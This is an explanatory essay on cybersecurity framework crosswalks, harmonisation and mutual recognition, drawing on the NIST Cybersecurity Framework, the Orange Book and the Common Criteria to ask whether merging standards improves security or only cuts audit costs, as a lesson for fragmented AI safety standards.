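# What cybersecurity framework crosswalks teach about fragmented AI safety standards

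## Overlapping standards and the ways to join them

A cybersecurity framework crosswalk is a table that maps the requirements of one set of security rules to those of another. Organisations use crosswalks because many of them must follow several sets of rules at once, and these often contain much the same requirements in different words. Governments and industry bodies have gone further by merging rule sets, and some have agreed to accept each other's inspections to avoid duplicate inspections. These efforts go back decades, long enough to examine whether joining the rules made systems safer or only made it cheaper to prove compliance.

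The same question now arises for AI. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The European Union adopted the AI Act, a binding law, in 2024 and added a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also publish their own policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models, called frontier safety frameworks. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish one.

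### Controls, frameworks and audits

A control is a specific safeguard or practice that an authority expects an organisation to have. A common example is multi-factor authentication, which requires users to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A framework is an organised set of controls or desired outcomes, and may be voluntary or binding.

The difference between a control and an outcome matters when comparing two frameworks. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, illustrate it with water pipes. One standard might set the pressure that a pipe must withstand and let the manufacturer choose the material. Another might require copper of a given gauge and diameter. A steel pipe could pass the first and fail the second, even though both standards address the risk of a burst.

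Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a standard. It includes laboratory tests and physical inspections, but for security frameworks the usual form is the audit, in which an assessor (a person or firm) checks records and other evidence against a list of requirements and reports findings. An independent body may then issue a certificate stating that the organisation meets the standard. A supplier's own statement that it does so is called a declaration. Accreditation is an independent check that the assessor is competent. Because a certificate describes the past, many schemes repeat some of the checks at intervals.

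A certificate covers only what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants assurance that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide that assurance, however carefully the laboratory tests the pot.

### Why several authorities write rules for one risk

Authorities have different mandates. *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes four agencies that send sensitive data to state governments. The data cover health insurance, criminal records, taxes and social security. All four agencies want the states to keep intruders out, but each works from its own law. The tax authority, for instance, has a confidentiality statute backed by criminal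 penalties. So each agency wrote its own security rules, and the details differ. One requires a system to lock a user out after three failed logins within 15 minutes, another after no more than three within 120 minutes. A third allows up to five, and the fourth requires a limit of three to five.

These rules differ but do not quite contradict each other. A state that locks accounts after three failures within two hours would seem to satisfy all four. Other differences are harder to accommodate. One state told GAO it had to buy hardware and software for several separate computing environments because the requirements varied.

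Sector and ownership add further requirements. An airline answers to transport regulators and, if its shares trade publicly, to the Securities and Exchange Commission. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) lists this pairing among those that could produce duplicate or conflicting requirements. A contractor that serves several federal agencies may have to document its security to each one.

Companies also face overlapping rules because of where they operate. *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023), from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), cites New York's security rules for financial firms and California's law on internet-connected devices as examples of state rules that sit on top of federal ones. Companies that operate abroad face foreign rules as well. Customers are a less obvious source of overlap. US regulators have typically regulated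 the banks or hospitals that rent from cloud providers rather than the providers themselves, and those customers then pass their obligations on by contract. A cloud provider can therefore end up subject to the rules of every sector it sells to.

Even a voluntary framework can acquire legal force. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that gives businesses a legal defence against liability for data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as those in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework.

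The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe the problem as one of coordination rather than too many agencies. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their reason is that abolishing or merging agencies would probably recreate the same difficulty inside larger bureaucracies. For example, if the tax office and the police were merged, they would still have different requirements for the same computer.

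### From crosswalk to mutual recognition

A crosswalk needs the least agreement, because anyone can draw one up, including a consultant or the regulated firm, and no authority has to change a rule. It also settles the least, because both requirements stay in force. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, point out that many mappings record that two requirements are related without recording how, for example whether they are equivalent, one is a component of the other, or they only overlap. A reader has to open both documents to find out.

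The next steps do need the authorities. ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) illustrates them with multi-factor authentication. Regulators first align by adopting a common vocabulary for managing the risk and agreeing that certain systems need access controls. They then harmonise by agreeing on which forms of multi-factor authentication count. In general, harmonisation replaces differing requirements for the same risk with a common set. In ONCD's version, the common set is a baseline, and a sector's regulator may still add rules for that sector's own risks.

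The next way to join standards is reciprocity, in which one authority accepts another's finding that a requirement has been met instead of checking again. For example, if one regulator has found that a company uses multi-factor authentication properly on a given system, a second regulator accepts that finding as proof and does not send an assessor.

Agreeing on the same rules does not ensure that agencies will accept each other's assessments. None of the four agencies in GAO's 2020 report had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the others, and officials from all four said they were not comfortable relying solely on another agency's work. Harmonising the rules would not remove some of their reasons. The tax authority had read other agencies' findings and found them unhelpful because the assessors had looked at different systems. The FBI's officials said they could not share their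 results at all. A finding applies to a particular system at a particular time, so two agencies with identical rules may still be able to reuse little of each other's work.

Mutual recognition is reciprocity agreed in both directions, usually between countries and usually for certificates or test results. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish agreements between governments, which can cover legally required tests, from arrangements among accreditation bodies or assessors, which may be private. Neither kind requires the two countries to have the same rules. A laboratory in one country can test a product against the other country's requirements, so the exporter doesn't need a second laboratory but still has to meet both sets of rules.

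### Two yardsticks

All these methods are meant to produce savings, which are easy to mistake for improvements in security. Audit cost is the money and staff time an organisation spends on showing compliance, excluding the cost of the safeguards themselves. Security outcome is what happens to the organisation in practice, such as breaches, losses and insurance claims.

Suppose a company is subject to four frameworks of 100 requirements each. Seventy requirements are common to all four, and the other 30 in each framework are unique to it. Four separate audits involve 400 checks. A merged audit checks each distinct requirement once, for a total of 70 + (4 × 30) = 190 checks. Merging the audits eliminates more than half of the checks but leaves the company with the same 190 safeguards it had before.

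If n frameworks have r requirements each, and c of those are common to all, checking the common requirements only once reduces the number of checks from nr to c + n(r − c), a saving of (n − 1)c. This formula does not measure whether the safeguards work.

The saving also depends on what "common" means. If half of the 70 shared requirements differ in some detail, such as a lockout limit, and each authority checks its own version, the merged audit makes 35 + (4 × 65) = 295 checks. This is roughly the difference between a crosswalk, which shows that the 70 requirements are related, and harmonisation, which makes them the same. The details do differ in practice. GAO found that between 49 and 79 per cent of each agency's requirements had a parameter that conflicted with at least one other agency's.

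Where requirements coincide, a single check can satisfy several standards. *AspisAI* (2026), a paper on software for automated compliance monitoring, gives the example of a rule about logins. The software checks for an approved policy, multi-factor authentication that is switched on, and coverage of at least 90 per cent. The company can then submit its evidence once for the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic protections. This reduces audit work but does not make the company's logins more secure.

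Audit costs are fairly easy to estimate. In GAO's 2020 survey, 24 states reported at least 188 assessments by the four agencies over three years and put their own spending on them at $43.8 million to $67 million, or very roughly $230,000 to $360,000 each. Security outcomes are much harder to measure. *Efforts Initiated to Harmonize Regulations, but Significant Work Remains* (Hinchman, 2024), testimony to the US Senate on behalf of GAO, reported that ONCD's staff thought it unrealistic to set outcome measures for the national cybersecurity strategy because the field in general had none. GAO disagreed and pointed to the Treasury's ransomware figures, which put the value of reported incidents in 2021 at about $886 million. That figure shows that losses can be counted, but it would not show whether a particular rule had reduced them, because a national total also changes with the number and skill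 of the attackers. Company representatives have also asked for metrics on whether cybersecurity mandates work, CU Times (2026) reported.

### How joining the rules could help or harm

Cheaper audits might still improve security indirectly. The most common argument is that they would free staff and money for security work. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) worked with one organisation that had assigned a tenth of its workforce to compliance alone, and many firms told ONCD that compliance spending drew resources away from their security programmes. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied organisations that add their own security measures to fill gaps in the mandatory programmes, which is work the freed staff could do. But regulated firms have an interest in lighter regulation, and the argument holds only if they put the savings into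 security rather than spending them elsewhere.

Merging overlapping rules could also make priorities clearer. A manager with 400 items spread across four lists has little help in deciding what to fix first, and one state official told GAO that dealing with differences between federal requirements left staff less able to concentrate on securing data. A single list could put the most valuable safeguards at the top. Some merged frameworks may only combine the old lists without ranking the items, so each one is worth checking.

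Harmonisation can do harm if the authorities negotiating a common requirement settle on the strictest version, or on the one that nobody objects to. The four agencies in GAO's report require states to keep audit logs, the records of what happened on a system, for ten years, seven years, three years (preferably seven) and one year. A common rule of one year would be the easiest to accept, but an investigator who discovered an intrusion after two years might find the evidence gone. In forensic science, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines a standard for auditing software that interprets DNA evidence, along with five published audit reports, and concludes that designing a standard to fit its users' existing practices can make it less effective. The paper covers a single standard rather than a merger of several, so it supports the worry only by analogy.

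The other danger is a shared blind spot. In a 2020 study, Stevens and colleagues read three US standards line by line, for tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. Even assuming perfect compliance, they found 148 security concerns. Compliance experts reviewed 49 of these, confirmed 36 from their own environments, judged 10 plausible and rejected three. These are expert judgements about risk, and the study did not count breaches. If every standard has gaps, an organisation under several independently written ones has some chance that one will cover what another missed, whereas organisations under a single merged standard all share the same gaps. Under the login rule in *AspisAI*, for example, a company with a tenth of its logins unprotected passes three standards at once.

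The same reasoning applies to assessors, and it complicates the 400-to-190 example. Suppose an auditor overlooks a broken control one time in five. If four auditors check it independently, all four will overlook it about one time in 600. Merging the audits removes no safeguards, but it removes three of the four chances to notice when one of the common 70 later fails. The value of those extra chances depends on how independent the checks were. Three state security chiefs told GAO that they had given several federal agencies the same kinds of documents, such as network diagrams and incident response policies, about the same computing environment. Four assessors who read the same diagram will tend to miss the same things, so repeating the check helps much less than the arithmetic suggests.

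## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and how a crosswalk is made

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a framework for reducing cyber risk in critical infrastructure, the power grids, banks and other systems a country depends on. The order told NIST to build on voluntary standards and industry practice as far as it could. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. Choi observes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that the framework closely resembles a risk management method NIST had already written for federal agencies under a 2002 law, and suggests that the short deadline may be the reason.

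NIST made minor changes to the framework in 2018 and released the current version, 2.0, in February 2024. Its core is a list of desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Wikipedia's article *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* counts 106 outcomes at the most detailed level. A typical one is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. The framework does not prescribe how to achieve these outcomes. An organisation describes which outcomes it achieves now, chooses those it wants to achieve, and plans how to close the gap.

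To show how each outcome can be achieved, NIST lists beside it the relevant passages of other standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, a long catalogue of controls for federal systems. These references made the framework a natural hub for mappings, and industry groups have asked regulators to align their rules to it. NIST's *Celebrating Two Years of CSF 2.0!* (2026) reports that version 2.0 has had over three million views and downloads, more than any other NIST technical publication.

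Connecting ten frameworks directly to each other takes 45 crosswalks, one per pair, but using one of the ten as a hub and connecting the others to it takes only nine. For n frameworks, the numbers are n(n − 1)/2 and n − 1. The hub replaces the other 36 crosswalks only if a reader can go from one framework through the hub to another without losing meaning, which often isn't possible.

### NIST's catalogue of mappings

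NIST collects mappings in a public catalogue, the National Online Informative References Program. Outside experts can submit tables relating their own documents to NIST's. Barrett, Keller and colleagues (2024) describe the process in the programme's guidance for submitters. The submitter fills in a NIST template and posts the result on a public website. NIST screens it and opens it to public comment for 30 days, and the submitter then has another 30 days to respond before NIST lists it as final. NIST published seven new mappings to version 2.0 in the framework's second year. NIST also accepts mappings to its other documents. In February 2026, P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for managing risks in the software supply chain, announced that NIST had accepted its mapping to a NIST guide on secure software development.

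A listing does not establish that a mapping is correct. The submission guidance mentions screening for accuracy, but NIST's *CSF 2.0 Informative References* (2024), the web page that hosts the tables, states that the agency does not test whether outsiders' mappings are correct and that a listing is not an endorsement. Where several mappings exist for the same two documents, *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) advises readers to prefer those that NIST has validated or that the document's owner produced.

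### From two texts to one table

Making a crosswalk is mostly careful reading. In the method that Scarfone and colleagues describe, which NIST applies to the catalogue, the mapper first writes down who will use the table and for what. This usually settles the direction of the mapping. NIST's *Informative References Quick-Start Guide* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that already follows the Cybersecurity Framework and wants to adopt ISO/IEC 27001. It needs to know which ISO requirements its existing work meets, which it doesn't, and which conflict with its current practices. A company moving from ISO to the Cybersecurity Framework needs the mapping in the other direction.

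The mapper also has to decide how finely to divide the texts. SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families, and each control may have enhancements. Mapping by family is quick but gives the reader little detail, while mapping every item can take too long. The mapper also needs to split compound requirements. Under one outcome in version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework, an organisation issues, manages, verifies, revokes and audits identities and credentials for authorised devices, users and processes. That is five actions for three kinds of thing, or 15 separate claims. A company might promptly revoke the passwords of departing employees but never audit the ones its software uses, and a single tick against the whole outcome would hide that gap.

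Two requirements can be similar in their wording, in their meaning, or in what happens when someone carries them out. NIST calls these the syntactic, semantic and functional rationales, and the choice of rationale can change how the requirements are judged to relate. For example, NIST's Privacy Framework, a companion document on personal data, repeats the Cybersecurity Framework's outcome about identities and credentials almost word for word, but says "individuals" instead of "users". The two outcomes only overlap when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. NIST's own mapping treats them as equal.

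The mapper then assigns a relationship. NIST's set-theory style has five:

| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | What meeting A does for B, in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content, perhaps in different words | Meets all of B |
| Subset | B contains everything in A, and more | Meets part of B |
| Superset | A contains everything in B, and more | Meets all of B |
| Intersects | A and B overlap, but each has something the other lacks | Meets part of B |
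| None | A and B do not overlap | Nothing |

Pairs with the same label can differ a lot, because a subset may cover nearly all of the larger requirement or only a small part of it. Submitters may add a score for the strength of the relationship, but NIST does not prescribe a method for calculating it.

NIST also accepts a "supportive" style, which records how one item helps to achieve another. The first item can be one possible way of achieving the second, a necessary part of it, or a prerequisite for it. Unlike the set-theory style, this style has a label for requirements that contradict each other. NIST reserves the word "crosswalk" for tables that record only that two items are related, although most people use it for all the styles.

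The mapper writes down the reason for each pair's label so that others can check it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a sample first and showing it to other experts, which reduces the effect of one person's bias. Checking can be harder when a standard is not free. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 27001:2022* (2025) has a column for the text of each ISO requirement, but in place of the text there is a note to buy the standard from ISO.

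Finally, someone has to revise the table when either document changes. If a revision only adds relationships, NIST opens it to another 30 days of comment. If a revision could force users to change what they built on the old table, NIST treats it as a new submission.

### Three access requirements

Even a carefully made table is easy to misread. These three requirements, from three NIST documents, all concern access:

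- **Broad access** (Cybersecurity Framework, version 1.1): the organisation limits access to its physical and logical assets, and to the facilities around them, to authorised users, processes and devices.
- **Physical access** (Privacy Framework): the organisation manages physical access to data and devices.
- **Encryption login** (SP 800-53): the system controls logins to cryptographic modules, the components that perform encryption, in a way that meets federal laws and standards.

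A company that meets the broad requirement by restricting access to all its assets also meets the physical access requirement, because it controls who can walk up to its servers. Meeting the physical requirement satisfies only part of the broad one, since a company with good locks on the server room may still let anyone log in over the internet.

The same asymmetry affects whole frameworks. Suppose a basic security scheme has 20 controls, each matching one of the Cybersecurity Framework's 106 outcomes. Some controls match the same outcome, so together they match only 15. The publisher could truthfully advertise that 100 per cent of the scheme's controls map to the framework, but a customer who adopted the scheme would have started work on only 14 per cent of the framework's outcomes.

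Encryption login also falls inside broad access, because logging in to a cryptographic module is a kind of logical access. So a bare crosswalk would link physical access to broad access, and broad access to encryption login. Someone who followed both links might wrongly conclude that a lock on the server room helps to meet the federal rules on encryption logins.

Some mappings can be chained. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. But if A and C are both subsets of B, as physical access and encryption login are here, they may have nothing in common. The same is true if A and C each overlap B, since they may overlap different parts of it. If a table records only that items are related, readers can't tell which of these cases applies.

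Even a sound chain does not prove compliance, because documents differ in how detailed they are. A company could achieve the broad outcome of restricting access to all its assets and still miss a detailed requirement within it, such as the federal standard for the login method its encryption uses. The catalogue's software can derive mappings between two documents through a third, but Keller and colleagues treat the results as a starting point for analysis, not as authoritative. They warn that implementing one requirement does not imply compliance with another, even when the two are labelled "equal".

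Longer chains of mappings need more caution. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) sought to link a public catalogue of attack techniques to the tasks in P-SSCRM, and found 125 routes through existing mappings among 33 frameworks. One route runs from the theft of unsecured credentials, through two NIST documents, to the use of automated security scanning tools. The link is plausible because a scanner can find passwords left in code, but the chain alone does not prove it. The paper used chains as one of four methods and looked for agreement among them.

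### Whether mappers agree

Nobody seems to have published a good study of how often independent experts, given the same two security frameworks, produce the same table. Keller and colleagues say that people's differing opinions lead to inconsistent results, but give no figures. The existing evidence comes from tiny samples or similar tasks.

*AspisAI*, the compliance software paper, checked seven of its mappings between the Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001 against NIST's. Four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to a different control in the same ISO family. With only seven cases, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be from about 20 to 90 per cent.

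A larger test comes from the analysis of threat reports. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers separately judged whether 147 labels in a dataset named the right attack technique. The paper measured their agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that chance alone would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper used a weighted version, which penalises near misses less, and reported 0.67, conventionally called "substantial". But the researchers were checking existing labels. Choosing a match from a hundred candidates is probably harder, so independent mappers may well agree less.

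Language models have so far done worse than people on the nearest comparable task. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had people and a model score the similarity of AI safety documents, topic by topic, on a five-point scale. The human scores were mostly within a point of each other, while the model's differed from theirs by one to two points on average. The paper suggests that the model lacked worked examples and detailed scoring rules, and newer models may do better. NIST's draft *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (August 2026) advises having an expert review AI-assisted mappings and recording where each one came from.

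Even a better model would be hard to score. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* points out that many mappings have no authoritative answer key, and that simple accuracy can mislead even where a reference set is available. In one of its examples, 60 per cent of controls belong to one category, so a program that always gives that category is right 60 per cent of the time. In the other, an accuracy of 85 per cent hides a kappa of only 0.4. By the formula for kappa, this happens when chance alone would produce 75 per cent agreement. Some researchers use one published crosswalk as the answer key, as *SMSI* (2026) does with a mapping from attack techniques to SP 800-53. That tests whether software can reproduce one group's mappings, which may be wrong.

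### The financial sector's shared profile

An industry can also use the Cybersecurity Framework to structure a single list of its own, which NIST calls a community profile. One of the best known is the financial sector's, maintained by the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit whose members are financial firms and trade associations. The profile condenses more than 2,000 regulatory provisions into about 300 statements, and a bank can assess itself against these once instead of working through each regulator's documents. Smaller institutions have fewer statements to answer.

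The reported savings come from an industry group, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, which published the first version of the profile in 2018 and compared it with a questionnaire that US bank regulators offered at the time. By the council's count, the profile had about half as many questions for the largest institutions and roughly a quarter as many for community banks. The number of questions is a rough guide to audit cost, since some take far longer to answer than others, and it doesn't measure whether banks suffer fewer breaches.

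The profile also does not bind the regulators. In 2024 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, announced that it would retire the questionnaire. It mentioned the profile among the tools that banks might use instead, but endorsed none of them and noted that examiners might raise matters the tools do not cover. The profile is therefore a crosswalk that gives banks a convenient set of statements to answer, while the underlying rules all remain in force.

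### Choi's criticism and the Ohio law

Choi objects that NIST's software guidance lacks the substance of a standard. The Cybersecurity Framework has no minimum requirements, and an organisation may leave any outcome out of its target. One outcome is that an organisation mitigates newly found vulnerabilities or documents them as accepted risks. Choi traces this outcome to the three SP 800-53 controls that NIST lists beside it. They call for continuous monitoring, regular risk assessments and the repair of vulnerabilities, but each organisation sets its own metrics, frequencies and response times. A company that repairs its systems within two days and one that takes six months could both say they follow the framework, and a crosswalk would show them as equal.

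This matters more when following the framework gives a business a legal defence, as it can under Ohio's 2018 data breach law. To qualify, the business must maintain and follow a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to one of six recognised frameworks, the first three of which are NIST documents. Choi calls it "quite nonsensical" to treat NIST's new frameworks as a threshold for liability when almost any organisation can claim to meet them.

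He also cites the record of federal agencies, which have had to manage risk in a similar way since the 2002 law. Critics called that law a paperwork exercise, and by one count security incidents rose by more than 1,120 per cent between 2006 and 2014. The figure is weak evidence against the method because attacks were growing everywhere in those years, agencies may have become better at noticing them, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law.

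NIST argues for flexibility because organisations face different risks and should spend their money where it does the most good. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner for an urgent repair that an online shop could make overnight, so one deadline would suit neither. Fixed rules can also go out of date before they are finished, and Choi's own history supports this. From 1965, NIST had to write uniform federal computing standards. Each took about three years, or five when NIST worked with an industry group. It later withdrew nearly all of them, and those that survived are mainly for encryption. In a follow-up to their study of three US standards, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues raised another risk of detailed rules, which is that generally useful guidelines can cause problems when people read them legalistically, as a checklist.

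Choi accepts much of this. He doubts that a single standard of care for software exists, and he wants lawmakers to allow for varied practices rather than expect NIST to supply a uniform rule. The dispute is therefore more about what a flexible framework is good for than whether the framework should be flexible. It can help a company plan its own security without giving others a way to judge the company. In Ohio, the word "reasonably" lets a court ask whether a six-month delay in fixing a known flaw was sensible for the business. The framework leaves the deadline to the business, so the court would have to look elsewhere for the answer.

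## The Orange Book, the Common Criteria and mutual recognition between countries

Governments have graded the security of commercial products since the 1980s, and since 1999 a growing number have accepted each other's certificates. The US Defense Department published the first grading scheme, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in August 1983. It is usually called the Orange Book, and a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) graded commercial computer systems against it. Lipner (2015) wrote *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* partly from memory, having reviewed the criteria before they were published. He later led Microsoft's programme for secure software development.

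### Grading computers that hold secrets

The Orange Book grew out of the military's need to protect classified information on shared computers. In the late 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once, and the Air Force's airlift command wanted to handle its occasional classified missions on a mainframe that people without security clearance also used. Discretionary access control lets the owner of a file decide who may read it. The military's researchers instead wanted mandatory access control, in which the system labels every file with its classification and stops any user or program from copying secret material to a place where someone with a lower clearance could read it.

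The Orange Book had seven classes, and mandatory control began at B1:

| Class | What the system needed |
|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection |
| C1 | Owners can control access to their files |
| C2 | Finer access control, with a record of users' actions |
| B1 | Security labels and mandatory access control |
| B2 | Also a search for hidden channels that could leak data, and severe penetration testing |
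| B3 | Also a small, tamper-resistant security core |
| A1 | Also a formal verification of the design |

Vendors had reasons to take part. Having a finished product graded was less intrusive than building systems to government specifications, as earlier plans would have required. The NSA's centre also expected a large market. It thought vendors would get their existing products graded C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really needed, because commercial customers would want mandatory controls too. Many vendors believed this. The Defense Department hoped that a bigger market would lower the high prices it paid for secure computers, according to Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook.

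Getting a grade proved harder than vendors expected. A 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframe files, as a likely C2 product, but RACF got only C1 in 1984. Discussion at the time focused on its failure to keep data from deleted files out of new ones, a control that IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Evaluators and vendors also disagreed about wording. One entry in an online forum they shared defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The Orange Book required access controls on "named objects", and the two sides disagreed over whether these included the channels that programs use to pass messages to each other.

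Evaluators also began to demand many more design documents for C2 and B1 products than the few the Orange Book listed for those classes. Vendors hired people to write them, and Lipner reports that the documents served to satisfy evaluators rather than guide the engineers. Taxpayers paid for the evaluation itself, which Anderson says could take two or three years. By then the product was out of date, so few people bought it and prices stayed high.

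By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its own high-security system that year for lack of a market. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and the military found them awkward. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure email, a system built on the standard mathematical model of mandatory control was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems usable by exempting some programs from the rules, but this undermined the model's guarantee.

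The NSA's centre then aimed for a lower level of security. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it as "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 20 evaluations between 1984 and 1990, and 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone, counting repeat evaluations of some products. The scheme succeeded by that measure, but most vendors had submitted their standard operating systems, and Lipner thinks it an open question whether they would have added the C2 features anyway. He judges that the scheme did more harm than good, because it diverted researchers and vendors into features that customers never used.

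### One product's route to a certificate

The Orange Book scheme was open only to US vendors. European countries set up their own, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, so a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. In the 1990s the governments harmonised the two sets of criteria by replacing them with a single standard, the Common Criteria, which is now also ISO/IEC 15408. An arrangement in 1999 added mutual recognition between countries.

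Suppose a Canadian company makes a firewall and wants to sell it to a German government agency. The company first looks for a protection profile, a document that sets out the security requirements for a class of products, in this case firewalls. It then writes a security target, which applies those requirements to its own product. The security target also states which parts and settings of the firewall the evaluation covers, and what is assumed about the environment in which the firewall runs, for example that administrators are honest.

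The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, determines how closely evaluators examine the product. The levels run from EAL1, which requires only functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level means more scrutiny of the claims in the security target, not more protections. A firewall with very few security features could in principle earn a high level if evaluators can verify that it has the few its maker claims.

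The company next hires a licensed laboratory, which tests the firewall and examines its documents. Canada's national certifier reviews the laboratory's work, issues the certificate, and publishes it with a report and the security target. The German agency can then accept the certificate without a second evaluation. After five years the certificate moves to an archive. If the company changes the firewall before then, a maintenance update can cover a small change, but a larger one may need more evaluation.

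An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). Anderson puts the cost at several million euros for a start-up that makes hardware for storing encryption keys. In *Faulty criteria*, Kash (2007) complained that delays forced US agencies to choose between a certified product that was practically obsolete and a current one that nobody had tested.

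### Who accepts whose certificates

The arrangement had 36 member countries by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. As of March 2023, 18 members ran national schemes and issued certificates, while the rest only accepted them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those from other countries. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and that few British buyers or developers wanted certificates.

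A government can recognise a certificate without placing much trust in it. A contact at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, told Anderson that the agency gives a foreign certificate "precisely the weight it deserves".

Until 2014 members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. They then agreed to lower the limit to EAL2, which took full effect in September 2017. Members still recognise checks up to EAL4 if a laboratory evaluates the product against a collaborative protection profile that includes them. Companies, laboratories and governments from several countries write these profiles together. So if the Canadian firewall has an EAL4 certificate based only on the company's own security target, Germany has to recognise it only up to EAL2.

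The members' official reason for the change was to make results comparable and reproducible without raising costs or delaying products. If every laboratory runs the same tests on every firewall, it matters less which country the laboratory is in. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post by a company that evaluates products, said more bluntly that some nations no longer trusted the others' certificates at the old levels. The two accounts are compatible, since a need to make results comparable implies that they weren't already. Anderson reports large differences in rigour. Germany's scheme has a reputation for being almost impossibly difficult and may cost three times as much as Hungary's, while Hungary and Spain let laboratories go easy on vendors. He adds that no one inside the system can say so publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

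The lower ceiling disadvantages governments that want more scrutiny. In a separate post, atsec (2012) objected that without a collaborative profile, governments can share the cost of evaluation only up to EAL2, whatever their needs.

The EU, by contrast, has moved towards closer integration. Its scheme, EUCC, also uses the Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025. Every member state must accept an EUCC certificate from any other, including at the higher levels that smartcard makers use. This is easier inside the EU because one law governs all the certifiers. Recognition outside the EU is less settled. Eurosmart (2023), a digital security industry association, called international recognition a significant uncertainty and asked member states to uphold the older arrangement until the EU had an equivalent. The Common Criteria Users Forum, a group that includes vendors and laboratories,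 told the international standards committee that mutual recognition was still on the agenda for its April 2026 workshop (CCUF, 2026).

Singapore and South Korea signed a much narrower agreement in October 2024. Since 1 January 2025, each has accepted the other's cybersecurity labels for consumer smart devices. Rules for such devices can be short. For example, Britain's planned requirements, as Anderson described them in 2020, included a ban on default passwords and a way to update the software. Two governments can also examine each other's schemes fairly thoroughly, while each of the 18 issuing countries in the Common Criteria arrangement has to trust 17 others. But the agreement saves less because it covers only one kind of product in two markets. Accepting a label also adds no safeguard to the device.

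### Who pays the laboratory

Under the Orange Book the government wanted the product, evaluated it and paid for the work. The Common Criteria adopted the European model, in which the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, as also happens with assessors in the payment card industry. Anderson considers this arrangement "fundamentally broken". Vendors look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish the soonest. A laboratory that cut corners under the European scheme could lose its licence, but he says this never happened.

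Mutual recognition gives a vendor with a weak product more to gain from choosing its laboratory. Suppose each laboratory would wrongly pass the product one time in five. If one pass is enough and the vendor can try five independent laboratories, its chance of getting a certificate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Real evaluations are too expensive to repeat five times, but a vendor can learn which laboratories are lenient before it hires one.

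Vendors also help decide what the laboratory examines. A vendor can submit a device's boot code for evaluation and leave out most of the operating system. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. They also cite a study of a version of Windows certified at EAL4 for use among well-managed, non-hostile users.

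Anderson argues that many buyers tolerate this because they want a certificate for legal protection. If a criminal defrauds a bank's customer, the bank can tell the court that it used certified equipment and so was not negligent. He draws on a 2006 model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in which a product's owner picks a certifier, the certifier may ask for changes, and users then decide whether to buy. In the model, the owner usually seeks a single certifier's endorsement and resists improving the product. Competition between certifiers raises quality only in some circumstances, for example when the certifiers care more about users than the owner does.

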